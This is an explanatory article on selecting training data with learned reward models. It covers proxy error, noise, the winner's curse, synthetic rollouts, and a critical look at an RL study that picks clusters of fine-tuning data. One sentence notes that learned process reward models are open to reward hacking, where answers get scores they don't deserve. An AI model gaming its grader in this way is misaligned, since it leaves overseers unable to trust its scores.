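# Choosing training data with learned reward models: how reward error affects selection and synthetic rollouts

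## What it means to let a learned score choose training data

Data selection means choosing which examples from a larger collection to train a model on. Developers of large language models filter and mix web pages, books and code before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Before fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts the model to a task, they pick among labelled examples or worked answers. Training on less data takes less compute, and it sometimes produces a better model, because large collections contain duplicates, wrong labels and text irrelevant to the task.

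For a long time developers chose training data by rule of thumb and trial and error. A more systematic method is to score each candidate set of examples by training a small model on it and measuring how well the model does, then keep the sets with the best scores. Even small training runs add up, so developers may train another model to predict the scores, and most candidates then never need a run. This can save a lot of compute, but the predicted scores can be wrong in several ways.

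### The selection problem

The task itself is short to state. There is a dataset D, a held-out test set, and a selection budget K, the number of examples one may keep. The target model M is the model that will finally train on the selected data. Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025), in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, write the goal as

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| \le K} \mathcal{L}_M(S \mid D_{\text{test}})$$

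The goal is to find the subset S that gives M the lowest test loss after training, where loss is a number that falls as predictions improve. Variants of this problem differ in what is chosen. In data mixing, the choice is a set of sampling weights over whole domains such as web text or code, as surveyed by Chen, Miao and colleagues in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), the choice is how many times each example appears, with zero for an example left out.

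Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic dataset. Measuring a subset's worth requires training on it, and Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry point out in *DsDm* (2024) that no convenient formula gives the trained model's loss as a function of the data. One run per subset is not enough, because their definition averages over the randomness of training. There are also too many subsets to try, since a dataset of 1,000 examples has roughly 10^85 subsets of size 50.

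Candidates also interact. Lejeune Herman, Suykens and Goos (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Selection with a Transferable Learned Value Model*, define the gain of a candidate i as the utility it adds to a selection L already made:

$$v_i = U(L \cup \{i\}) - U(L)$$

If two examples are near-copies of a useful example, adding either one to the training set gives a large gain, but then adding the other gives hardly any. A selection method therefore cannot score every example once and take the top of the list.

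Finding the best training subset is hard even when scoring a subset doesn't require training a model. *Nearly Optimal Subdata Selection* (2026) studies linear regression and related models, where a formula gives the worth of a subset directly (the determinant of its information matrix, which measures how precisely the subset fixes the model's coefficients). Finding the exact best subset is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the dataset grows.

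More computing power would not remove every obstacle either. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (Inane, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a selected subset into compression error, which is how far the best subset of that size falls short, and selection error, which is how much further the chosen subset falls short. For budgets below a third of the data, the paper constructs classification problems in which a good subset always exists but no selector can reliably find it. With n training examples and v validation examples, the expected error stays above a constant times n/(n+v), however long the selector computes. The error can approach zero only if the validation set is far larger than the training set, which is unlikely when the aim is to use less data. The problems contain rare kinds of example, some of which will matter at test time, and the sample has too little information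 to tell which. The constant is tiny, about 0.000015 at a 5% budget, and the problems are artificial, so the theorem does not predict losses in practice. It does show that no selector can be guaranteed to find the best subset on every problem.

### A chain of stand-ins

Developers care about the target model's test performance, but practical methods replace it with a quantity that takes less compute to obtain, and often do so twice. First, developers train a proxy model, a smaller language model that requires less compute, on the candidate subset and evaluate it. The resulting score is the measured reward. A learned reward model, often a small neural network, then predicts the measured reward from a description of the subset, without training a proxy model on it. Some papers call the measured reward the "true" reward, which is accurate only in comparison with this prediction.

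The proxy can mislead because it is small, because developers train it briefly or on a subsample, or because its evaluation differs from the final test. Chen and colleagues write that using proxies "inevitably introduces bias", and that methods which carry a data mixture straight over from proxy to target assume that both models would rank the candidate mixtures similarly. This assumption often holds. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes on 25 pretraining corpora, and the ranking by 150-million-parameter models picked the better of two corpora for a one-billion-parameter model in about 80% of comparisons.

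The learned reward model adds errors of its own. Because its purpose is to reduce the number of measurements, it has few measured subsets to learn from and must extrapolate to the rest. Lejeune Herman and colleagues list three conditions for this to work: the real utility must be computable on some training tasks, the gain must be at least partly predictable from what is visible at selection time, and the relation between the two must carry over to the new task. Even when these conditions hold, if the measured reward is a misleading proxy, the model's predictions will be misleading too, however accurately they match it.

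An invented example may help. A shop wants to fine-tune a language model to guess the star rating of a product review. Its reviews fall into six clusters and the budget allows two of them, which leaves fifteen possible pairs. The shop's engineers measure eight pairs with a proxy model, one run each. They then fit a learned reward model that assigns points to each cluster and adds them up. Three of the fifteen pairs look like this:

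| Pair of clusters | Target model's test accuracy | Measured reward (proxy accuracy) | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen + books | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| Kitchen + toys | 81% | 73% | 72% |
| Phones + chargers | 77% | no run | 75% |

If the engineers could see the target model's accuracy, they would choose kitchen and books. Using the measured reward, they choose kitchen and toys, and final accuracy is three points lower. Using the predicted reward, they choose phones and chargers, and it is seven points lower. Phones and chargers had each done well alongside other clusters, but their reviews are nearly alike, and adding up their points cannot account for that.

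*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes a real predictor of this additive kind, the linear datamodel, which estimates a trained model's loss as a sum of weights, one for each training example in the subset. The search is then trivial, because the best subset of size n is the n examples with the lowest weights. The calculation leaves out interactions between examples.

Researchers often report how well a stand-in agrees with the real outcome as a correlation, which is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates the most that choices made task by task could lose when only the correlation is known, and finds that with fifteen or more options, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing in the worst case.

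### Noise and bias

Kitchen and toys scored 73% in a single run. Suppose the engineers retrain the proxy many times with different random seeds (the seed fixes the model's initial weights and the order of the examples), and kitchen and toys averages 70%, against 71% for kitchen and books. Then the original lead was noise, error that averages to zero over repeated measurements. The overestimate for phones and chargers is bias, error that keeps the same direction however often one measures. The additive predictor will overestimate that pair every time the engineers refit it on fresh measurements, because its formula has no term for the redundancy.

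Noise in real measurements can be as large as the differences that selectors try to detect. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to two accuracy points between reruns of the same one-billion-parameter model on the same corpus. The noise seems to be larger with small subsets. In the fine-tuning experiment of *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), four runs on the full data scored within a tenth of a point of each other, while at 20% of the data the standard deviation between seeds was 1.59 points. That estimate comes from only two seeds, but the study relied on it to treat a gain of 2.9 points from additional data as within the noise. If the standard deviation is two points, averaging four runs reduces the standard error to one point and averaging sixteen reduces it to half a point, but this requires a lot of extra training, which the proxy was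 meant to reduce.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example of bias in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a large web corpus, and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates, using two similar learning rates. The learning rate sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts a model. The original corpus gave better validation loss and downstream benchmark results at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better at the slightly higher rate. One of these results must be wrong about which corpus is better for a well-tuned target model, and running more seeds at the same learning rate would only make the wrong answer seem more certain.

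Bias that shifts all candidates equally does not harm selection, because it leaves their order unchanged. For example, averaged over seeds, the shop's proxy falls more than ten points short of the target model on both kitchen pairs, but the candidates share this shift, so it does no harm. Selection suffers when error differs between candidates, as noise does. Choosing the top score then tends to favor candidates whose errors happen to raise their scores, an effect known as the winner's curse.

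### Two things called a reward model

In the training of chatbots and reasoning models, "reward model" usually means a model that grades one answer to one prompt. Some of these, called preference models, learn from pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one. Many use the Bradley–Terry objective, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) mentions in connection with the Skywork Reward model. The objective fits scores r so that the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Other reward models judge correctness. *AgentV-RL* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to a complete solution, from process reward models, which score its steps.

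A verifier checks whether an answer is right, and it can be exact, for example when it runs a program against its tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. Learned graders are less dependable. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models can be biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking, in which an answer gets a high score it doesn't deserve.

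None of these graders estimates how training on an answer would affect the model. A correct, well-written solution to a problem that the target model already solves may get full marks and teach the model nothing, and its tenth near-copy will get full marks too. An accurate predictor of a subset's value would rate these additions close to zero. Developers still choose data by keeping the examples that answer graders rate highly, which also assumes that good answers make good training examples.

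### Learning from imagined experience

A predictor of subset value can rank a list of candidates, and it can also help train a program that builds a subset step by step. The terms for this second use come from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions give good results. The *state* is the present situation, which for the shop is the set of clusters picked so far. An *action* changes the state, for instance by adding the toys cluster. The *reward* is the number that follows the action, here the change in the proxy's score. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training aims to improve it. A *rollout* is one run through the task, recorded as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, from an empty selection to a full budget. Many methods store past steps in a *replay buffer* and draw from it repeatedly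 during training.

Each step takes a lot of computation when every reward requires a training run. In 1990, Richard Sutton's *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* proposed Dyna, a general method for learning when experience is hard to obtain. A Dyna program alternates between learning from the world and learning from a learned model of it. Rawat (2026) describes the loop in modern terms in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. The program takes a real step, learns from it, and uses it to update the model. It then draws K situation-action pairs it has met before, uses the model to predict what would follow, and learns from these K imagined steps by the same rule it uses for real ones. A sequence of imagined steps is called a synthetic rollout.

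Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tried this on a six-by-nine maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. He compared programs that took 0, 10 and 100 imagined steps for each real one. Imagined steps sped up learning a great deal, and the program with 100 had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, it had already learned good moves across much of the maze, while the program without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal, because it learned one more move per trip.

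The model of the maze was accurate there, or soon became so. Sutton's abstract for *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting* describes learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect", and he also tested what happens when the world changes after the program has learned it. He let three versions of Dyna learn a short path, then blocked it after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions found the detour after about 800 further steps, and the third collected almost no further reward. In another maze he opened a shortcut and left the old route intact. Only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. When the model is too optimistic, the program runs into the new wall and can discover the mistake, but when the model is too pessimistic, the program may never encounter the evidence against it. The same asymmetry should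 hold in data selection, where a subset that the learned reward model underrates is unlikely to get a training run.

Data selection is easier to simulate than a maze in one respect. Adding a cluster to a selection always gives the old selection plus that cluster, so the learned model only has to predict the reward. Any error in a synthetic rollout is therefore reward error.

Such error affects the two uses of a learned reward model very differently. When the model ranks candidates, developers can run the proxy on the top few before committing to any, so an overrated candidate wastes a run. Lejeune Herman and colleagues use their predictor to guide a search over subsets, with a separate penalty for redundancy and no policy to train. When the model labels synthetic rollouts, its predictions enter the replay buffer alongside real measurements, and the policy learns from predictions that no training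 run has checked. Jha and colleagues, whose program picks clusters of fine-tuning data, tried both uses on the same four datasets.

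## A test case: reinforcement learning that picks clusters of fine-tuning data

Jha and colleagues at Stanford University published their study in September 2025. They tested methods that use a learned reward model and policies that learn only from measured rewards. The measured-reward policies should be considered first because they provide the baseline for judging how a learned reward model helps or harms selection.

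The study is small. Jha and colleagues presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on constrained optimization. Their poster at another NeurIPS workshop, on learning from unreliable data, has the same abstract and headline figures. No expanded version or direct follow-up seems to have appeared.

### From a dataset to 64 clusters

The method starts with an embedding model, bge-small-en-v1.5, which turns each training example into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups the examples into 64 clusters. As in the shop example, the program starts with an empty set and adds one whole cluster at a time until it reaches the selection budget. Jha and colleagues call each complete rollout an episode.

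The budget in the main experiments is 5% of the data. Five percent of 64 clusters is 3.2, so an episode has three or four additions, and some of the experiments set the budget at exactly one sixteenth, or four clusters. The number of possible sets of four is

$$\binom{64}{4} = \frac{64 \cdot 63 \cdot 62 \cdot 61}{4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = 635{,}376$$

That is too many combinations to measure them all, but few enough to search. If the program picked individual examples instead of clusters, the number of ways to choose 5% of the smallest dataset in the study would have about 8,500 digits.

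Clustering makes the search possible, but the program can't select a good example from a bad cluster without taking the whole cluster. Jha and colleagues tried random search on one dataset with 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 clusters. Accuracy improved as the clusters got finer, but running time grew roughly with the square of their number, so they settled on 64. The budget is also set in clusters rather than examples. Because k-means clusters can differ in size, two sets of four may hold quite different amounts of data.

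### One episode

The reward for adding a cluster a to a selection s is the change in a score f, which rises as the proxy model's loss L falls:

$$R(s,a) = f(L_{\text{after}}) - f(L_{\text{before}}), \qquad f(x) = 5 - 2\ln(2x)$$

The study tried three rewards, and the main one uses loss on validation examples. The program draws 64 examples from each selected cluster, trains the proxy on them and computes this loss. The constants in f give the empty selection a score of zero, which corresponds to a loss of about 6.1. The reward is the difference between two scores, so the constants cancel and it simplifies to 2 ln(L_before / L_after). Cutting the loss by a fifth therefore gives the same reward whether the loss was high or low.

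Here is an invented episode on app reviews:

| Cluster added | Proxy's training examples | Validation loss | Score f | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6.09 | 0.00 | |
| Games | 64 | 1.50 | 2.80 | +2.80 |
| Banking apps | 128 | 1.20 | 3.25 | +0.45 |
| Puzzle games | 192 | 1.25 | 3.17 | −0.08 |
| Messaging apps | 256 | 1.00 | 3.61 | +0.45 |

Banking and messaging each cut the loss by a fifth and earn the same reward. Puzzle games mostly repeat what the games cluster already covers, and the loss rises slightly. Apart from rounding, the four rewards add up to the final score of 3.61, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The same four clusters would earn the same total in any of the 24 possible orders. The individual rewards still help the learning program identify which additions raised the score.

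Even when the proxy trains on all four clusters, it makes only eight weight updates, because it passes over its examples twice and updates once per 64 examples. The target model makes about 1,000 updates when it trains on 5% of ANLI, one of the study's datasets. Training the proxy briefly reduces the compute needed for the reward, but the reward then reflects how a model responds to the data in its first few steps.

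### How DQN and PPO learn what to add

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates a quantity Q(s, a): the total reward from adding cluster a to selection s and then choosing well until the budget runs out. In the study, its input is the mean and variance of the selected clusters' centers, and its output is one number per cluster. The program ignores clusters it already has and usually picks the one with the highest number. After each addition, training moves Q(s, a) toward

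$$r + 0.99 \, \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where r is the measured reward and s' is the new selection. In the episode above, puzzle games earned −0.08. If the network currently estimates that the best next addition is worth 0.45, the target is −0.08 + 0.99 × 0.45, or about 0.37. An addition that lowers the score at once can thus still get a high value if it leads to a good set. The DQN also learns from a replay buffer of past steps.

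The program has to try some additions at random to find good sets. Jha and colleagues began with entirely random choices and multiplied the share of random ones by 0.99 after every episode. After 100 episodes, 37% of choices were still random, and the share reached its minimum of 1% only near the end of the 500 episodes. The program can try at most 500 complete sets in that time, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible sets of four. A policy that does well must therefore generalize from the measured sets to the rest, even without a separate reward model.

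Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly learns the probability of choosing each available cluster, using a network called the actor. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. Training makes an addition more likely if it led to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it led to less. PPO limits how much each update can change these probabilities. It also ran for 500 episodes. In a "warm-start" variant, the critic first learned from the measured rewards of single clusters. Jha and colleagues also tried both algorithms with random network distillation, which adds a reward bonus for reaching unfamiliar selections.

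### The results

All the models come from one family, MobileLLM. The 600-million-parameter version is the main proxy, the 125-million version replaces it in some runs, and the 1.5-billion version is the target. The four datasets are classification tasks:

- **ANLI** asks whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (162,400 training examples).
- **GooglePlay** asks for the sentiment of a review, with five possible labels (98,836).
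- **MetaHate** asks whether a text is hate speech (1,051,165).
- **MMLU** has multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects (99,842).

The baselines are the full dataset, a random 5%, the 5% of examples on which the proxy has the highest loss, the 5% on which it has the lowest, and a random search that builds sets of clusters at random, measures their rewards and keeps the best. The table gives the target model's test accuracy in percent.

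| Training data | ANLI | GooglePlay | MetaHate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 64.8 | 68.1 | 83.2 | 49.4 |
| Random 5% | 54.2 | 58.3 | 72.6 | 40.9 |
| Highest loss | 57.4 | 21.9 | 84.0 | 37.3 |
| Lowest loss | 57.1 | 22.6 | 77.8 | 23.0 |
| Random search | 55.6 | 59.3 | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| DQN | 57.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 44.3 |
| PPO | 54.2 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 44.8 |
| PPO, warm start | 56.2 | 60.2 | 88.0 | 44.2 |

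GooglePlay is the best case for DQN, which beats random selection there by 7.3 points and random search by 6.3, and comes within 2.5 points of training on the full dataset. On MMLU, every version of DQN and PPO beats every 5% baseline, though the smallest lead over random search is half a point. DQN also has the best ANLI score among the methods that select data, but it leads the simple rule of picking the highest-loss data by 0.2 points, and PPO only ties with a random subset.

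Jha and colleagues write that all their learned policies "consistently outperform" the random and heuristic baselines. Their table contradicts this on MetaHate, where DQN scores 3.2 points below a random subset and PPO almost 12 points below it. Both still score below the random subset with the exploration bonus, DQN at 70.9% and PPO at 59.5%. The highest-loss rule, which needs no learned policy, scores 84.0%.

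The best selected 5% subset falls 7.2 points short of the full dataset on ANLI and 3.7 points short on MMLU. The abstract's claim that the selected 5% matches or outperforms the full dataset across the four tasks is therefore also too strong. The headline gain of 10.8 points over full data comes from MetaHate, where a method that searches with a learned reward model reached 94.0%.

The results don't support recommending any single method. DQN is best on ANLI, PPO with the exploration bonus on MMLU (45.7%), and the search with a learned reward model on the other two datasets. The study compares seven learned methods, and its headline results come from whichever did best on each dataset. Someone with a new dataset would have to choose a method before seeing the test results, or spend the compute to try several and pick one on validation data. The winner's curse applies to methods as well as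 to subsets, so the best of seven test scores probably overstates how well its method works.

The margins also depend on settings within one method. Jha and colleagues tried four versions of DQN with the larger proxy, varying the network, the state description and how examples were sampled from a cluster. On ANLI, the four versions scored 57.6%, 56.0%, 54.9% and 52.9%, so two did worse than random search. The main table includes only the best version. But that version also came first on MetaHate and GooglePlay, which would happen by luck one time in sixteen if the four were equally good.

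According to the paper, the warm start improves PPO by up to 27.1 points, from 60.9% to 88.0% on MetaHate, but this comparison also changes the size of the proxy. A more detailed table in the appendix shows that the 88.0% run used the 125-million-parameter proxy and the 60.9% run used the 600-million-parameter one. With the larger proxy in both runs, the warm start adds 12.2 points.

### How much could be chance

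The results come without error bars, but a reader can calculate the part of the noise that comes from the limited size of the test sets. At these accuracies, the standard error is about 0.9 points on ANLI's 3,200 test examples and 0.3 points on MetaHate's 25,000. DQN's lead of 0.2 points over the highest-loss rule on ANLI is well within this error. Its deficit on MetaHate is much too large for test sampling to explain.

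Training adds its own noise, which can be larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They had previously treated smaller differences as effects of better data, and a subset they had picked with a quality score was no better than a random one of the same size. From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that it would take about 11 seeds for each method to reliably test a difference of 6.3 points, which is also the size of DQN's lead over random search on GooglePlay.

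Their models were much larger than MobileLLM and their task was different, so the figure does not carry over directly. Noise also varies widely between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation was 0.07 points on one task and 18.2 on another, a small dataset that, like ANLI, tests whether one text follows from another. Results on GooglePlay might be as steady as on the first task or much less so, and only repeated runs would show which. Repeated runs are also needed to interpret odd results such as the 35.3% that DQN with the exploration bonus scored on ANLI, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. The policy may have picked very poor data, or one training run may have failed.

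### Why a random subset is hard to beat

On GooglePlay, both loss-based rules score near the 20% expected from guessing among five labels, while a random subset scores 58.3%. Beating the loss-based rules there is therefore weak evidence that a selection method works, and random selection is the baseline that matters. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) compared random selection with five measures of example difficulty in larger models. They fine-tuned models of seven and eight billion parameters on three multiple-choice datasets, and random selection often matched or beat the difficulty measures.

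Their explanation is coverage. They clustered each dataset and measured how far a subset's distribution over the clusters diverged from that of the full data. Accuracy tended to fall as divergence grew, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They then built a selector that makes as many clusters as the budget has examples and takes one example from each. It roughly matched random selection on the three datasets. It did better than random selection in most comparisons on a broad mixture of instructions, where a random sample is less likely to be balanced. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation does not establish that better coverage causes higher accuracy.

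Picking four whole clusters out of 64 does nearly the opposite. If the clusters are equal in size, the selection's divergence from the full dataset is about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with close to 0 for a large random sample. Yet DQN beats random selection on three of the four datasets, when it should lose on all four if the coverage account is right. This may be partly because a cluster of similar texts can still contain every label. Jha and colleagues found that ordinary k-means tends to preserve the overall proportions of labels within clusters. When they forced each cluster to hold a single label, results were worse with few clusters and many labels, because a small selection could not include every label.

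In a comparison with the 125-million-parameter proxy, DQN did not beat random selection when it kept one thirty-second of the clusters, and it took longer. When it kept one sixteenth or one eighth, it did better than random selection but needed about an extra hour of computing. The search was easiest at one thirty-second, with only 2,016 possible pairs of clusters, so the small amount of data and the reward are more likely explanations for the failure. Training on the full dataset gave the best accuracy in that comparison but took more than twice as long as selecting and training on one eighth. These times exclude tuning DQN's settings, which can take substantial time because the method is so sensitive to them.

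### Does a varied reward predict success?

Jha and colleagues hypothesize that selection worked better on datasets where the choice of clusters made more difference to accuracy. They plotted the sets of clusters that their program had explored and colored each by the proxy's validation accuracy. Accuracy varied widely between sets on MetaHate and GooglePlay. It varied least on ANLI, where the best selected subset also falls furthest short of the full dataset. The hypothesis makes sense, because if every subset is about equally good, even a perfect selector can gain little over a random choice.

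The gain over a random subset is a fairer test of the hypothesis than the gap to the full dataset, since a task may simply need a lot of data. The best learned method gains 3.4 points on ANLI, 4.8 on MMLU, 10.1 on GooglePlay and 21.4 on MetaHate, which fits the hypothesis. DQN's results, taken alone, do not fit it, because DQN gains 3.4 points on both ANLI and MMLU and 7.3 on GooglePlay but loses 3.2 on MetaHate. A selector can gain or lose more when subsets differ a lot. The seven learned methods score from 50.5% to 94.0% on MetaHate, compared with 41.7% to 45.7% on MMLU.

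Four datasets are few for a pattern like this, and the plots cannot separate real differences between subsets from noise in the measurement. If the two are independent, their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\text{measured}) = \text{Var}(\text{real}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})$$

A dataset could therefore look varied because its subsets really differ, or because a proxy trained for so few steps gives noisy results. Measuring the same few sets again with new seeds would distinguish the two. This matters because selection can help only if the subsets really differ.

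## How an error in the score becomes an error in the selection

Selecting training data by an imperfect score poses the same problem as choosing which plants or animals to breed by a measurement, such as yield, that only partly reflects the genes they pass on. The formula breeders use to predict how much the next generation will improve also gives the gain from selecting data.

### The gain from keeping the top scores

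Let V be a candidate's true value, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_V across all candidates. The selector sees only a score S = V + E, where the error E is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ_E, independent of V. Suppose that both V and E are Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell curve. The correlation between score and value is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_V}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

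Its square, ρ², is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. It is also the share of a high score that one should believe. For Gaussian variables, the average true value of candidates with score s is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \mu + \rho^2 (s - \mu)$$

Now keep the top fraction p. If the scores are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this means keeping everything above some threshold t. The average rescaled score of the kept candidates is the selection intensity i:

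$$i = \frac{1}{p}\int_t^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \frac{\varphi(t)}{p}$$

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, and the integral is simple because the slope of φ at z is −zφ(z). For a 5% budget, t is 1.645 and the height there is 0.103, so i is 0.103/0.05, or about 2.06. For a 50% budget, i is 0.80. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2020), a set of lecture notes on breeding, gives 2.67 for 1%, so cutting the budget from 5% to 1% raises i by only about 30%.

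In the original units, the kept scores lie iσ_S above the mean, where σ_S is the standard deviation of the scores. Only the share ρ² of that lead is real, and σ_V equals ρσ_S, so

$$\text{gain in average true value} = \rho^2\, i\, \sigma_S = \rho \times \sigma_V \times i$$

This is a version of what Walsh and other geneticists call the breeder's equation. If candidates' true values have a standard deviation of one accuracy point, the gains in points are:

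| Share kept | Intensity | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.62 | 1.65 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Selecting with a poor score under a strict budget gains about as much as selecting with a good score under a loose one. All the gains are proportional to σ_V, which fits Jha and colleagues' hypothesis that selection works better where subsets differ more.

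The formula gives the average value of the kept candidates when each is valued separately. If candidates overlap, the value of the whole selection can be much lower than that average suggests. Overlap doesn't matter if each candidate is a complete subset and the developer picks only one. The expected maximum of K standard Gaussian draws then replaces i, and it is 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16.

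The formula can also help a developer decide whether to use extra compute to rescore candidates or to score more of them. Suppose a developer keeps 5% of candidates using single-run scores with a correlation of 0.3, and now has enough compute for sixteen times as many runs. Running each candidate sixteen times and averaging the scores would raise the correlation to 0.78 and multiply the gain by 2.6. Scoring sixteen times as many candidates once each, and keeping the same number, would raise the intensity to 3.04 and multiply the gain by only 1.5. If the correlation had started at 0.8, rescoring would multiply the gain by only 1.2, so scoring more candidates would be better. Rescoring reduces noise but does not remove bias.

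### The winner's curse

The kept candidates' scores lie iσ_S above the mean, but their true values lie only ρ²iσ_S above it. The difference is the winner's curse:

$$\text{average overstatement} = (1 - \rho^2)\, i\, \sigma_S$$

With a 5% budget and a correlation of 0.3 between score and true value, the selected candidates' scores average 6.88 points above the mean and their true values average 0.62 points above it, so the scores overstate their value by 6.26 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the overstatement is 0.93 points. The errors average zero over all candidates but are positive on average among those selected.

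*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses this effect as "regressional Goodhart", named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Selecting for high scores partly selects for candidates whose scores were raised by random error. The kept candidates are still better than average, but by less than their scores suggest.

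The usual correction is shrinkage, which multiplies each candidate's lead over the mean by ρ². In the first example, 6.88 × 0.09 recovers the true lead of 0.62 points. A developer can estimate ρ² by rerunning some candidates, since the variance between reruns of the same candidate estimates σ_E². Shrinkage multiplies every lead by the same factor, so it leaves the ranking and the selection unchanged. But it gives a more accurate estimate of the selection's benefit, which helps a developer decide whether to use the selected data at all.

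### A test on instructions that models rewrite

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in language models that improve their own instructions. These models select instructions, not training data, so the results apply to data selection only through the statistics that both kinds of selection share. In each round, a model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores each version on a small selection set and replaces the current instruction if the best version scores higher. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). A set of 600 held-out items gave a much more accurate estimate of each instruction's true quality.

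The formula above gives the overstatement, with a selection intensity of 1.03 for the best of four. Its noise term includes only the error that differs between the four versions. The rest of the error is the same for all four, because the loop compares each version with the same current instruction on the same items.

To check this model of the noise, Hu and Tang scored every version in some runs on the held-out items. They repeatedly split those items into a small set for simulating selection and a larger set that stood for the truth. In nine settings, with 8 to 256 selection items, they measured what share of the winner's lead over the average version was real and compared it with the share the model implies. The two shares differed by 0.064 on average, or by 0.034 when the model used the actual distribution of effects instead of a bell curve. This is a close fit, but the model's inputs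 came from the same data, so the fit supports the model's form more than its ability to predict. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real.

In a harder test, they also applied the model to loops that had only their own small selection set, using estimates from earlier pilot runs. For 72 first-round replacements, the average overstatement with 16 items was 9.1 points, and the model gave 9.0. The agreement holds only on average. On Banking77, the observed overstatement was 12.9 points, and the model gave 7.0.

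The main experiment, whose design was fixed in advance, ran eight seeds for each of four combinations of model and task. After 20 rounds, loops with 16 selection items ended with an instruction that scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the held-out ones. In loops with 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. A larger selection set also improved held-out accuracy on TREC, where the smaller model's gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but produced no detectable improvement on GSM8K.

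Hu and Tang tried several rules that require stronger evidence before each replacement, to avoid bad replacements caused by lucky scores. None of them beat the greedy rule, which accepts any measured improvement, over whole runs. With 16 items, a rule based on shrinkage ended 2.1 points below the greedy rule on average. A rule that picked the winner on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance. Requiring a statistically significant improvement clearly did harm on TREC, where it lowered results by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

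One possible reason is that greedy selection becomes less likely to replace the current instruction when a loop keeps reusing the same items. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later versions have to beat that score. A stricter rule may then reject real improvements without preventing many bad replacements. The results fit this explanation, though the experiment did not isolate it.

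Scoring each loop's first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This check added a tenth to the compute for a 16-item loop. The remaining error is as large as many of the gains.

Scoring an instruction requires no training, so the error comes mostly from which items happen to be in the selection set. A measured reward for training data also contains seed noise, which differs between candidates. This added noise should make the winner's curse worse, according to the formula.

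### Errors that change which candidates win

So far the noise has been Gaussian, independent of value, and equally large for every candidate. Other errors of the same average size can be harmless or much more damaging.

As in the shop example, an error that is the same for every candidate leaves their order unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such an error cannot make the true reward decline as a developer picks the top-scoring candidate from a larger and larger pool. It matters only when the developer compares candidates with something outside the pool. For instance, if the error raises every candidate's score by two points, the developer may wrongly prefer the top-scoring candidate to a dataset already in use.

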